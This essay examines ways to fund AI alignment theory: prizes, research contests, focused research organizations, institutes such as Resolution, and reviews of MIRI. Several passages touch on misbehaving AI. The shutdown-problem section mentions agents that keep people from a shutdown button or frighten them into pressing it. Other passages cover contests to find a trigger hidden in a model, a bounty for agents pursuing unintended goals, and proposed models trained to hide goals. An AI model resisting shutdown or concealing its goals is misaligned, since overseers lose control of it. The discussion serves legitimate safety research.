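Some of the best evidence on inducement prizes comes from English farming. Each year the Royal Agricultural Society of England announced which machines it wanted improved, and a year later its engineers tested the entries. They ran reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. The next year they awarded it to an improved version of one of the rejected machines.

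Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, compared 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards in the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939 with British patent records. Their most reliable results come from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines in a fixed order, so it couldn't simply offer prizes wherever inventors were already making progress. In those years, inventors took out 8% more patents on a type of machine for each extra medal on offer, but less than 1% more when the prize money doubled. Patents that owners later paid £50 to renew rose by 18% per medal, though this estimate is sensitive to whether the calculation adjusts for prize money. Over the whole century, neither medals nor money had a clear effect on patents.

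Medals probably mattered because they helped sell machines. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but a winner could advertise the society's approval. An alignment theorist has no product to advertise, though a respected prize might help them get a job.

Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes what farmers wanted. Some inventors may have just switched from one type of machine to another. The 2011 working paper found no sign that this explained the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), accepts that it was part of the explanation.

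A prize may also fail to attract the most valuable work. *Prestige and Profit*, which covers several thousand prizes of the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. Inventors had to choose because the society at first refused to reward patented inventions. A theorist can't patent a definition of a goal, but could take a job at an AI company that would benefit from the idea.

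Even a numerical target can lead to a dispute. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. The full sum required accuracy within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s with a very accurate watch, which was accurate enough on a voyage to Jamaica. But the law also required a practical method, and officials wanted to know whether other makers could copy the watch. The dispute over the conditions, which Brunt and colleagues call acrimonious, lasted until 1773. Harrison had also received several advances over decades of work, so the prize was partly a series of grants.

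The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. A team backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it in 2004. According to Brunt and colleagues, the 26 teams spent over $100 million in total. On average, each team spent nearly $4 million for a chance of winning worth about $385,000. The teams presumably also hoped for fame or a space tourism business, and alignment theory offers less of either. Accounts of famous prizes tend to leave out failures such as a similar $30 million prize for a private Moon landing, which expired in 2018 without a winner.

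### Medals for past work

With a recognition prize, the funder doesn't have to describe a solution in advance, because the judges can see the work they are rewarding. But the prize comes too late to pay for that work. A funder who wants more research has to hope that the prize will change what the winner or other people do next.

The Fields Medal goes to mathematicians under 40, partly to encourage further achievement. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared medallists with contenders who had similar early careers but never won. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, but the medallists published less afterwards. Borjas and Doran attributed about half of the fall to medallists trying unfamiliar subjects, where each paper takes longer. A funder of investigator awards hopes for this kind of exploration, though a funder who counts papers would call the result a failure.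 The study can't show whether the new subjects were worth the lost papers.

Prizes may have more effect on everyone else. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes and 11,539 topics associated with their winners. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way for the previous ten years, in papers, citations and the number and standing of researchers. Ten years after the prize, the topics associated with it were ahead on every measure:

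| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Researchers who stayed | 55% |
| New researchers | 37% |
| Leading scientists from the discipline | 47% |

Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper. In biomedicine, where Jin and colleagues could check, extra NIH funding didn't explain the growth. But they describe the relationship as non-causal. Prize committees may recognise a promising topic before its publication record looks unusual, in which case the topic would have grown anyway. The study also linked a prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, including some the committee may not have had in mind.

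The growth was larger when the winner had started on the topic recently. This is a problem for conceptual alignment, because recent theories are the hardest to judge. A committee that waited ten years could choose more reliably, but its prize might attract fewer people to the topic. A reader commenting on OscarD's post suggested an annual "Nobel prize for ai safety" in which prestige would matter more than money. The emphasis on prestige fits the evidence on farm medals, but the agricultural society could test a plough before endorsing it, which is harder to do with a theory of alignment.

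### Contests on alignment problems

Alignment contests have mostly rewarded partial ideas. Over 40 people or teams entered an early contest in late 2017, and *AI alignment prize winners and next round* announced six winners, who shared $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won for classifying the ways Goodhart's law can take effect. A commenter on the fourth round's *Announcement* wrote that the number of entries had fallen by about 30, and suspected that the polished winning entries had discouraged newcomers.

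The best-documented contest concerned eliciting latent knowledge. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples the center had published. A strategy that was new to the center could win $50,000 if it seemed especially promising or if refuting it took a new idea. Entrants could win without solving the problem, and could also win money for a new counterexample.

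Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round, the largest award listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing false footage in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so a person watching sees nothing wrong. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. A reporter that imitates human belief switches from "stolen" to "safe", so training could penalise sudden switches.

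The center's counterexample was a model that represents the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the model's internal state but greatly changes what that state describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change suddenly too, so the penalty might favour the wrong reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The judges admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying different standards in the two halves of the contest. They had already considered most of the approaches, but several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. No one won $50,000, and the problem remained open. The center's later work on the problem focused on formalizing the presumption of independence, roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated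 until there is a reason not to.

The contest paid $274,000 in prizes, which would fund the research in the earlier example, at $200,000 a year, for less than a year and a half. That seems a reasonable price for getting so many people to work through a hard problem, which was one of the contest's stated aims. The contest may also have helped the center recruit. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later joined the center, but he already worked on alignment at OpenAI and might have joined anyway.

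AI Alignment Awards ran two contests in 2022 and 2023. One was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 for entries of about 500 words. Some machine-learning researchers objected that the criteria were subjective and that the judges came from a small circle. The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to grade entries precisely.

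According to the AI Alignment Awards results, there were 118 entries and seven main prizes, worth $5,000 to $16,000 each. Two of the winning entries contained theorems. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements for an agent conflict:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, whatever the chances of shutdown. Otherwise it would sometimes pay to influence whether it gets shut down.

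The conflict is easy to see with four actions and some invented values.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A is better in both cases. It must prefer B to C, because the chance of shutdown is the same and 9 is more than 2. For the same two reasons, it must prefer C to D and D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular, as are those of any agent that meets both requirements.

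A judge can check this in a few minutes, which makes it an ideal prize entry. Deciding how much it matters is harder. Nate Soares, who judged it, expected it to be a useful tool for analysing proposals.

Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for two more general theorems on the shutdown problem and a partial solution, which he and others later tested on simple agents. Most of the other winners had partial ideas. John Wentworth thought that one $11,000 proposal wasn't "particularly promising" but that its author, Thane Ruthenis, understood part of the problem unusually well. The contest in effect rewarded the same quality a funder might look for in an interview with Alice. Three researchers won $6,000 for a paper on using AI to write tests of AI models. They had published it in December 2022, so the prize can't have been why they did most of the work.

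Newer contests have offered money for results that are easier to check. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) asked for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals and rewarded nine of 295 submissions. Each winning submission was in effect a counterexample to the claim that an agent does what people ask. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find a hidden trigger planted in an AI model. This contest rewarded a full solution, and the organisers knew the answer in advance, which nobody does in conceptual research.

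### Paying for research years later

Retroactive funding means paying for work after it has proved useful. It resembles a recognition prize, but its supporters hope that researchers will expect the payments and choose their work accordingly. It seems well suited to new definitions, because the funder can wait until their value is clear. OscarD adds that donors whose investments are growing quickly could pay more later, and that advanced AI might by then help judge the work.

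Theorists need income before a prize is awarded. Suppose a fund promises $1 million in ten years for the best new definition of a goal. If a theorist sees a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance that the fund will still exist, their expected payout is $50,000. That is worth about $19,000 today if they could otherwise earn 10% a year on their money. An investor could pay the theorist now in return for a share of any later reward. Manifund tried a market of this kind in 2023, but only with small forecasting projects.

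Existing retroactive payments for alignment are small. Before its contest opened, the Alignment Research Center gave $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals. The Corrigibility Research Fund's $75,000 also went to existing research. In a neighbouring field, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a finished study of how experts and forecasters judged risks to humanity's survival. It had not funded the study, though it had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future work. These awards were unexpected, so they can't show whether theorists would choose different problems if they expected to be paid later.

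Judges also have to decide who deserves the credit. One of the four early winners wrote under the Alignment Research Center's announcement that without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, they would have been only half as likely to have the idea. So half of the idea's value depended on both people. The winner proposed splitting that half equally, which would give Viteri 25% of the prize. This split is the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint gain. It worked because the winner remembered the comment and was generous. A fund would have much more trouble dividing credit among dozens of people ten years later.

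### When entrants solve the wording

If a prize has a written target, entrants will look for the easiest way to meet it. The shutdown problem illustrates how hard it is to write a good target. Suppose the target is an agent that shuts down whenever someone presses a button. An agent could meet it while keeping people away from the button or frightening them into pressing it, so the rules must forbid both preventing and causing the press. Thornley's definition includes both conditions and also requires the agent to pursue its goals competently otherwise, which rules out entries that do nothing.

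With the shutdown problem, people found these gaps before anyone offered millions of dollars for a solution. A target based on test scores could hide a gap from the funder as well. In a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the prize could go to a reporter that imitates human belief, which is the failure the research was meant to prevent.

Entrants can meet a prize's target honestly and still produce work that the sponsor doesn't fully use. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved the company's predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. The target was precise and the team met it, but Netflix never used the full winning system because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work.

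A panel of experts could judge the purpose of an entry as well as its wording. OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and mentions a possible award of billions of dollars if a varied panel agrees that somebody has solved the problem. Entrants might study the judges' tastes instead of the problem, and experts would need a lot of time to read entries. Theorists would also need another source of income until the panel agreed.

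In a quick 2022 study, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered a very large alignment prize and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a good enough question. Its author guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract about 175,000 hours of research. If someone won a $1 billion prize, that research would cost about $5,700 an hour. The estimate of hours is very rough because it rests on a guess about how many hours the million-dollar Millennium Prizes had attracted in mathematics. The author recommended going ahead only if nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question and a sceptic had tried to find faults in it.

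Smaller prizes along the way would limit the damage from a badly worded question, since the funder could correct it between rounds. OscarD suggests paying for partial results and promising failures if entrants share them. Netflix got more use from an intermediate prize than from its final one, adopting two methods from the team that won its first annual progress award.

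## Focused research organizations and institutes with core funding

Prize entrants have to find their own staff and money. A funder that can describe a solution precisely may do better to pay a team to build it, which is the idea behind focused research organizations (FROs). If nobody can describe the solution yet, the funder can support an institute and let its researchers choose their own problems.

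### How a focused research organization works

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques set out the FRO model in a 2020 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. They wanted to pay for tools and datasets that many scientists would use but nobody had enough reason to make. For example, a $30 million machine might cut the cost of an experiment from $10,000 to $5,000. It would pay for itself after 6,000 experiments, but no single laboratory runs that many. A company could build it, but would earn little if it gave the design away.

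In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* compares science to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where players need basic inventions before advanced ones. Marblestone and Gamick ask scientists and funders what is missing near the trunk, where one tool could lead to many discoveries. They then discard any project that a university, company or government laboratory could manage. They think perhaps 100 to 200 suitable gaps remain.

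An FRO typically has 10 to 30 full-time staff and a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and lasts three to seven years. Everyone works on the same product under a chief executive, as in a start-up. Convergent originally set precise milestones years in advance, as DARPA does with its contractors, but teams couldn't predict what they would learn. It now fixes the overall goal and the points at which a bad result should end the project. Teams revise their short-term targets several times a year and, in terms of Manso's model, can change their methods but not the goal.

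A research tool achieves little if nobody adopts it, so each FRO looks for users early and plans who will take over its product, such as a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. Because an FRO has a fixed life, funders don't keep supporting it after its work is done, but its staff will eventually need other jobs. Marblestone and Gamick say this hasn't stopped them recruiting good people, although large technology companies still outbid them for some posts.

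### What the first organizations have produced

Convergent Research had launched ten FROs by the end of 2025. The table covers the seven named in Convergent's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025). Most of the results come from Marblestone's interview in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*.

| Organization | What it works on | Reported result |
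|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Mapping the brain's wiring at a hundredth of the cost | New mapping methods |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Measuring proteins | A 27-fold improvement in value for money |
| EvE Bio | How drugs act on targets in the body | The largest map of these interactions |
| CWorthy | Removing carbon dioxide with the help of the ocean | A global atlas of where one method works best |
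| Cultivarium | Tools for studying unfamiliar microbes | An automated laboratory for putting DNA into them |
| Lean FRO | Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Software that AI mathematics companies build on |
| Forest Neurotech | Brain implants that use ultrasound | A device in an early human safety trial |

Ten FROs would cost $200 million to $500 million over their lives, at $20 million to $50 million each. More than 30 philanthropic organisations and several government bodies have contributed.

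The products are real and some have many users. But almost everything known about them comes from people who founded FROs or promoted the idea. Convergent called all seven projects "successful" while they were still running, and FAS published the original proposal. No independent evaluation seems to have compared FROs with similar projects in universities or companies.

The claim about proteins shows why one would be useful. Marblestone and Gamick write that the team's methods let researchers analyse nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In the FAS interview, the figure is a 27-fold gain in "cost-performance", and in FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), it is a 27-fold reduction in cost. If all three refer to the same work, as seems likely, the last version is the most doubtful, because running 27 samples at once doesn't cut the cost of collecting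 and preparing each one.

It is hard to tell how much credit the FRO deserves for the spread of Lean. Leonardo de Moura began developing the language at Microsoft in 2013, ten years before the FRO took it on, and volunteers had already built a large library of mathematics in it. The FRO gave Lean a paid engineering team just before AI companies discovered how useful it was. Lean would probably have spread anyway, but perhaps more slowly and with worse software.

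Few FROs have completed their planned terms. Convergent's first two, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, started in 2021 according to MIT, although E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* gives 2022 as E11 Bio's launch year. Marblestone reports that a few FROs have become new non-profits. Cultivarium's next step is a British programme for research contractors, which Watertown Bio describes as a joint effort of Renaissance Philanthropy and ARIA, a UK government research agency.

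The best-known commercial result is Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that grew out of Forest Neurotech. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* reports that Forest will continue as a non-profit and work with the company. Two of Forest's co-founders have major roles at Merge, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. A donor could count this as a success, since investors will now pay to develop the technology. But founders who expect to own part of a later company have a reason to steer a public project towards that company's needs.

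A fair test would compare the FROs that a funder backed with good proposals that it narrowly turned down. In Britain, Convergent Research and ARIA reviewed nearly 100 applications and gave five teams a six-month residency to develop their ideas. Convergent has since announced two new organisations from that programme. The other three teams would make a useful comparison group, but one far too small to support any conclusions.

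### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The NSF is about to try something similar on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it announced a programme called Tech Labs, with awards of $10 million to $50 million a year (Zhang, 2025, *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*). In May 2026 it renamed the programme X-Labs and promised up to $1.5 billion over ten years. Adam Russell, who runs it, told Ruiz (2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*) that the attraction was the chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects".

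| Phase | Length | Maximum award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 12 months | $1.5m | Plan the research and set up an independent organisation |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | $50m a year | Build the technology |
| 2 | Varies | Not fixed in advance | Refine it or spin it off |

The NSF requires a Phase 1 team to control its own money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and to make decisions "in days not weeks". A university can host the team at first but can't keep a veto. But the NSF pays only after a team completes a milestone and the agency accepts the result, so a team that learns something important by failing may go unpaid unless the NSF agrees to change the milestone. Teams can request changes, so their freedom in practice will depend on how programme staff respond.

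In December 2026, the NSF made its first selections, entering Phase 0 negotiations with seven teams working on scientific instruments. Chicago Quantum Exchange, which hosts one of the teams, reports more than 300 applicants. Funding all seven at the maximum for three years of Phase 1 would cost $1.05 billion, or 70% of the whole budget. The NSF announced five topics for 2026, so it will have to drop many teams or give them much less than the maximum. R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* noted that the agency had not said how many teams would advance.

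None of the five topics is AI alignment, although one is AI for physical systems. Daniel Correa, who heads FAS, defends X-Labs as an experiment that uses about 2% of the NSF's research budget. But the NSF will learn little from the experiment unless it also tracks the teams it rejected.

### Alignment problems that an FRO could take on

Marblestone advises would-be founders to have an answer to "What will you build?" rather than propose "to solve a general area" or to investigate a question. The NSF likewise excludes proposals to advance several lines of research without a defined mission. A theorist who wants to find out what a goal is can't meet either requirement, because the answer would be the result of the research.

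A well-described problem may still not suit a focused research organization. Researchers can say what a solution to eliciting latent knowledge would do, but they can't measure how close they are to one, so the organization's managers could not sensibly decide in advance when to stop or change course.

Some tasks that would help theorists do fit the model, such as building a library of alignment theorems in Lean. The team could start with the 2018 result on debate and then translate later theorems, with the goal of letting a theorist check a new proof in a day. The library would also show exactly which assumptions each theorem depends on, though not whether any of them hold for a real AI model.

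Another suitable product is a collection of AI models, each trained to hide a fact or a goal. Engineers would record how they trained each model and release it to anyone with a method for exposing what it hides. A milestone might be 100 models whose secrets existing methods fail to expose. Testing a method on the collection could quickly show that it fails, but couldn't prove that it works when nobody knows what a model is hiding, because the engineers already know what these models hide.

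An FRO could also build software that records how a large model changes during training, so that small groups could test theories of learning without building their own tools. Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent is already looking into FROs for controlling AI systems, and the British call for proposals included mathematics for safe AI.

In each case, conceptual research has to come first, because the library needs definitions worth formalising and the collection needs a theory of which kinds of secrets matter. A funder who started with the FRO might get excellent software based on the wrong theory. Lean had a decade of development before it moved into an FRO.

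### What makes a research institute productive

Supporters of new research organisations accept that basic science needs a different funding arrangement from tool-building. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* proposes one award for basic-science institutions and another for non-profits that build tools. An institute with core funding can change its research without asking the funder to approve a new project. The funder still reviews the institute, but usually as a whole.

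The historian and sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth and colleagues studied nearly 300 major discoveries in twentieth-century biomedicine, identified mainly from scientific prizes, and compared research institutions in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The institutions with several major discoveries tended to be small and to cover a moderate range of fields, with frequent contact between researchers in different fields. Their leaders could recognise promising directions and criticise people's work without discouraging them. Large institutions with many separate departments and layers of management did worse.

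This evidence is useful because it covers many institutions, not just one famous laboratory. But the researchers knew which institutions had succeeded when they described their leaders. They might have called a director who ignored outside advice visionary rather than stubborn because the laboratory had won a Nobel Prize. This bias is less likely to affect the findings about size and departments.

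The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, with a dozen Nobel Prizes, is the usual example. The UK's Medical Research Council has supported it and the small unit it grew from since 1947. Max Perutz, who led both, began working on the structure of haemoglobin in 1937 and solved it in 1959. For most of that time, a reviewer deciding on a three-year renewal would have seen many X-ray photographs and no structure. Perutz at least knew what an answer would look like, but a theorist studying goals may not.

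The Howard Hughes Medical Institute modelled its Janelia campus, which opened in Virginia in 2006, partly on the Cambridge laboratory. It kept groups to about six people, paid for their research itself and did not offer tenure. Janelia has since produced microscopes and sensors that neuroscientists use widely. One of its first recruits, Eric Betzig, shared a Nobel Prize in 2014, but he and Harald Hess had built the crucial microscope in Hess's living room before the campus opened. Janelia deserves credit for spotting Betzig, but his prize doesn't show that its way of organising research works.

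Pierre Azoulay, whose study of Hughes investigators supports funding people, is sceptical of block funding for institutes. According to Pacheco-Torgal (2026), Azoulay argued in *Science* that such institutes replace one bureaucracy with another and can concentrate power in a few unaccountable people. Ordinary grants are slow and cautious, but they pay for training graduate students, and a scientist who falls out with a director can take a grant elsewhere. Someone who loses a post at the only institute in a small field has fewer options.

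### Small teams and large ones

Hollingsworth's preference for small institutions fits a much larger study of teams. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects with the disruption index. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to be in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten wrote highly cited papers more often, but usually developed ideas that were already prominent. The pattern also appeared when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes, so differences between scientists don't fully explain it.

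The study found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones when a major government agency had funded the work. The three researchers suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that applicants may write what they think reviewers want, or that a small team may feel bound by its plan. Core funding could avoid all three problems if the institute's own managers didn't recreate them.

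This evidence shares the weaknesses of the disruption index it relies on. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* questions both the link between disruption and team size and the decline in disruption over time. Team size here also means the number of authors on a paper. An institute of 80 people can publish papers with two authors, so the evidence doesn't show that a funder should prefer small organisations, though it is a reason to let small groups inside a large one work on their own ideas.

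### Resolution

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is the largest attempt to build such an organisation for alignment theory. Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate approach to alignment and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The other founders are two of his colleagues from the institute and four people from Timaeus, a small alignment non-profit, including Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work there. The founders expect to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

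AI companies train a model, look for bad behaviour in situations they control, and correct what they find. Resolution argues that this gives them little reason for confidence about situations they can't try in advance, such as a model managing a large project for months. It wants theory to provide principled reasons to expect good behaviour there too.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training time and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simple learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then change how people train real models so that the assumptions come closer to being true, though nobody knows how close they need to be.

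The organisation will work on several theories at once, including debate and other ways of supervising stronger AI systems, the mathematics of learning, game theory and agent foundations. A few research directors will choose their own research, hire their own teams and report to Irving. The founders describe the theories as separate bets, "all of which could fail", and hope that any one success would increase confidence in alignment.

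But they also say the theories need each other. Even if honest argument is the best strategy in theory, debate is useless if training never leads a model to that strategy, so debate needs help from learning theory. If two projects each have an independent 20% chance of success, the overall chance is 36% when either would be enough and 4% when both have to succeed. This dependence is a good reason to put the researchers in one building, but it weakens the claim that they are spreading the risk.

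The founders think speed matters because superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months, they have only six exchanges in three years. Colleagues who see each other daily can find out much sooner that one group can solve a problem blocking another. Hollingsworth's findings give this some support, although contact between fields was only one of several features of the institutions he praised.

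### Using AI to do theory

Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that prove theorems, write code and run experiments. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer because it provides a second way to reject bad ideas. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning behind this slogan.

Say an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. An experiment lets through all the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, leaving 10 good ideas and 99 bad. A theoretical check with the same error rate then cuts the bad ideas to about 10. About half of the remaining ideas are now good, compared with fewer than one in ten after the experiment alone.

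The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An AI system that misunderstands what honesty means could design a misleading experiment and prove a theorem about the same wrong definition. The founders accept that some errors will be very hard to catch and that automation may not work in time. They plan to keep people involved, because AI systems are still worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

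### A $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving agreed to give Resolution $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

Neither condition requires research results, such as a set number of papers or a benchmark score, so Resolution's theorists can abandon a bad idea without losing the money. That is a sensible way to fund research whose value will be hard to judge for years. But about a third of the grant still depends on things people can count. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this gives Resolution's leaders a reason to put more effort into growing and somewhat less into deciding whether to grow. The strength of this incentive depends largely on whether Coefficient judges hiring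 by the number of people hired or by their quality.

| | Typical FRO | NSF X-Lab, Phase 1 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One tool or dataset | One new technology | Several theories of alignment |
| Staff | 10 to 30 | No set number | 40 to 80 planned |
| Money | $20m to $50m in total | Up to $50m a year | Up to $160m |
| What later payments depend on | Varies by funder | Completed milestones | Hiring and computing needs |
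| Planned end | After 3 to 7 years | Review after 2 to 3 years | None announced |

The sum is large for a field where a theorist may need little more than a salary. At $150,000 a year each, it would pay 80 theorists for about 13 years. Resolution will spend the money faster because it pays well above non-profit rates and needs engineers, security staff and a lot of computing power. Its founders believe that AI companies may refuse to share their best models with organisations that can't keep them secure, and that one large organisation can afford security more easily than several small ones.

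Coefficient could instead have paid for about 150 seven-year investigator awards at $1.05 million each. It would have had trouble finding 150 suitable theorists, and grantmakers would have needed far longer than six weeks to choose them. One large grant saves grantmakers time by leaving many decisions to Irving and the research directors. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few people's judgement.

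Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so if it lost interest, every theory in the portfolio would lose support at once. Depending mainly on one funder has worked for the Cambridge laboratory for decades, but that funder, the Medical Research Council, had a long-term public mission. A philanthropic funder can change its priorities quickly. Resolution's founders want to raise money from others after they have shown that their approach works.

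They chose not to join an AI company, partly because they would want to say so publicly if they found that alignment is much harder than companies hope. They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few ideas. Resolution could narrow in the same way as it grows, if urgent requests or a shared set of AI tools draw its groups towards similar work. Giving research directors control over hiring should help, but the directors all still report to one person.

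### Effects on smaller groups

Resolution's first staff came from two groups already working on alignment, so at first it moved researchers within the field rather than adding new ones. The UK institute lost people from the team that had run the Alignment Project. The founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage for everyone else. They also don't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, which could leave newcomers with fewer places to learn.

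The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is a smaller organisation with a narrower aim. Its few theorists have spent most of their time on one family of questions. After working on eliciting latent knowledge, they turned to heuristic arguments, which explain a model's behaviour less strictly than a proof and may change when someone notices a missing fact. In 2023 the center's team for testing AI models left to become a separate organisation, METR. The split separated the measurable work from the theory, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies is best.

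The center still hasn't solved its original problem, and a larger budget might not have helped. Its focus lets a few people pursue one idea in depth, but they could all be wrong about it. Resolution can try more ideas, and its founders want to combine several, including heuristic arguments. They also say the center is now expanding.

Timaeus is somewhere between the two. It began in 2023 with a single approach, singular learning theory. Resolution's founders say the theory now has practical uses on models with billions of parameters. They also say it can show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, so they wanted to combine it with research on supervision.

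Three years after regrantors first backed Timaeus, its researchers made up much of the founding team of Resolution, a $160 million organisation. Resolution could use its small regranting budget to give other young groups a similar start. Its directors will understand unfamiliar theory better than most grantmakers, but they may also be quicker to support ideas that fit their own.

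## Judging conceptual progress without an agreed metric

Resolution's directors, like anyone who pays theorists, will have to judge which unfamiliar ideas are making progress. The longest documented attempt to judge this in alignment began in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2020 it had recommended four grants to MIRI, totaling $14.6 million.

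### The reviews of MIRI

MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and a research agenda, agent foundations, that few outsiders understood. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more new staff. One result was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. Ordinary probability theory gives this a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. A sensible person would say about 1/10, and MIRI wanted a theory that explained why.

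Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's programme on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

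The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

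Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that much partly because it doubted its own assessment of the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a stronger case for the research that was easier to evaluate, or some new benefit from MIRI's other work.

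Logical induction changed the decision sooner. Two of the reviewed papers had each solved part of the problem. One method kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so the probabilities of statements known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing many digits of π it would treat 5 and 3 as equally likely values for a later digit. The simplest versions of the two methods conflicted, but logical induction achieved both aims. It treats probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can bet, and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake.

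A leading machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed this result very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* cites that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The funder had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. Dewey thought a mature version of the research had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI, which he considered enough to justify some support.

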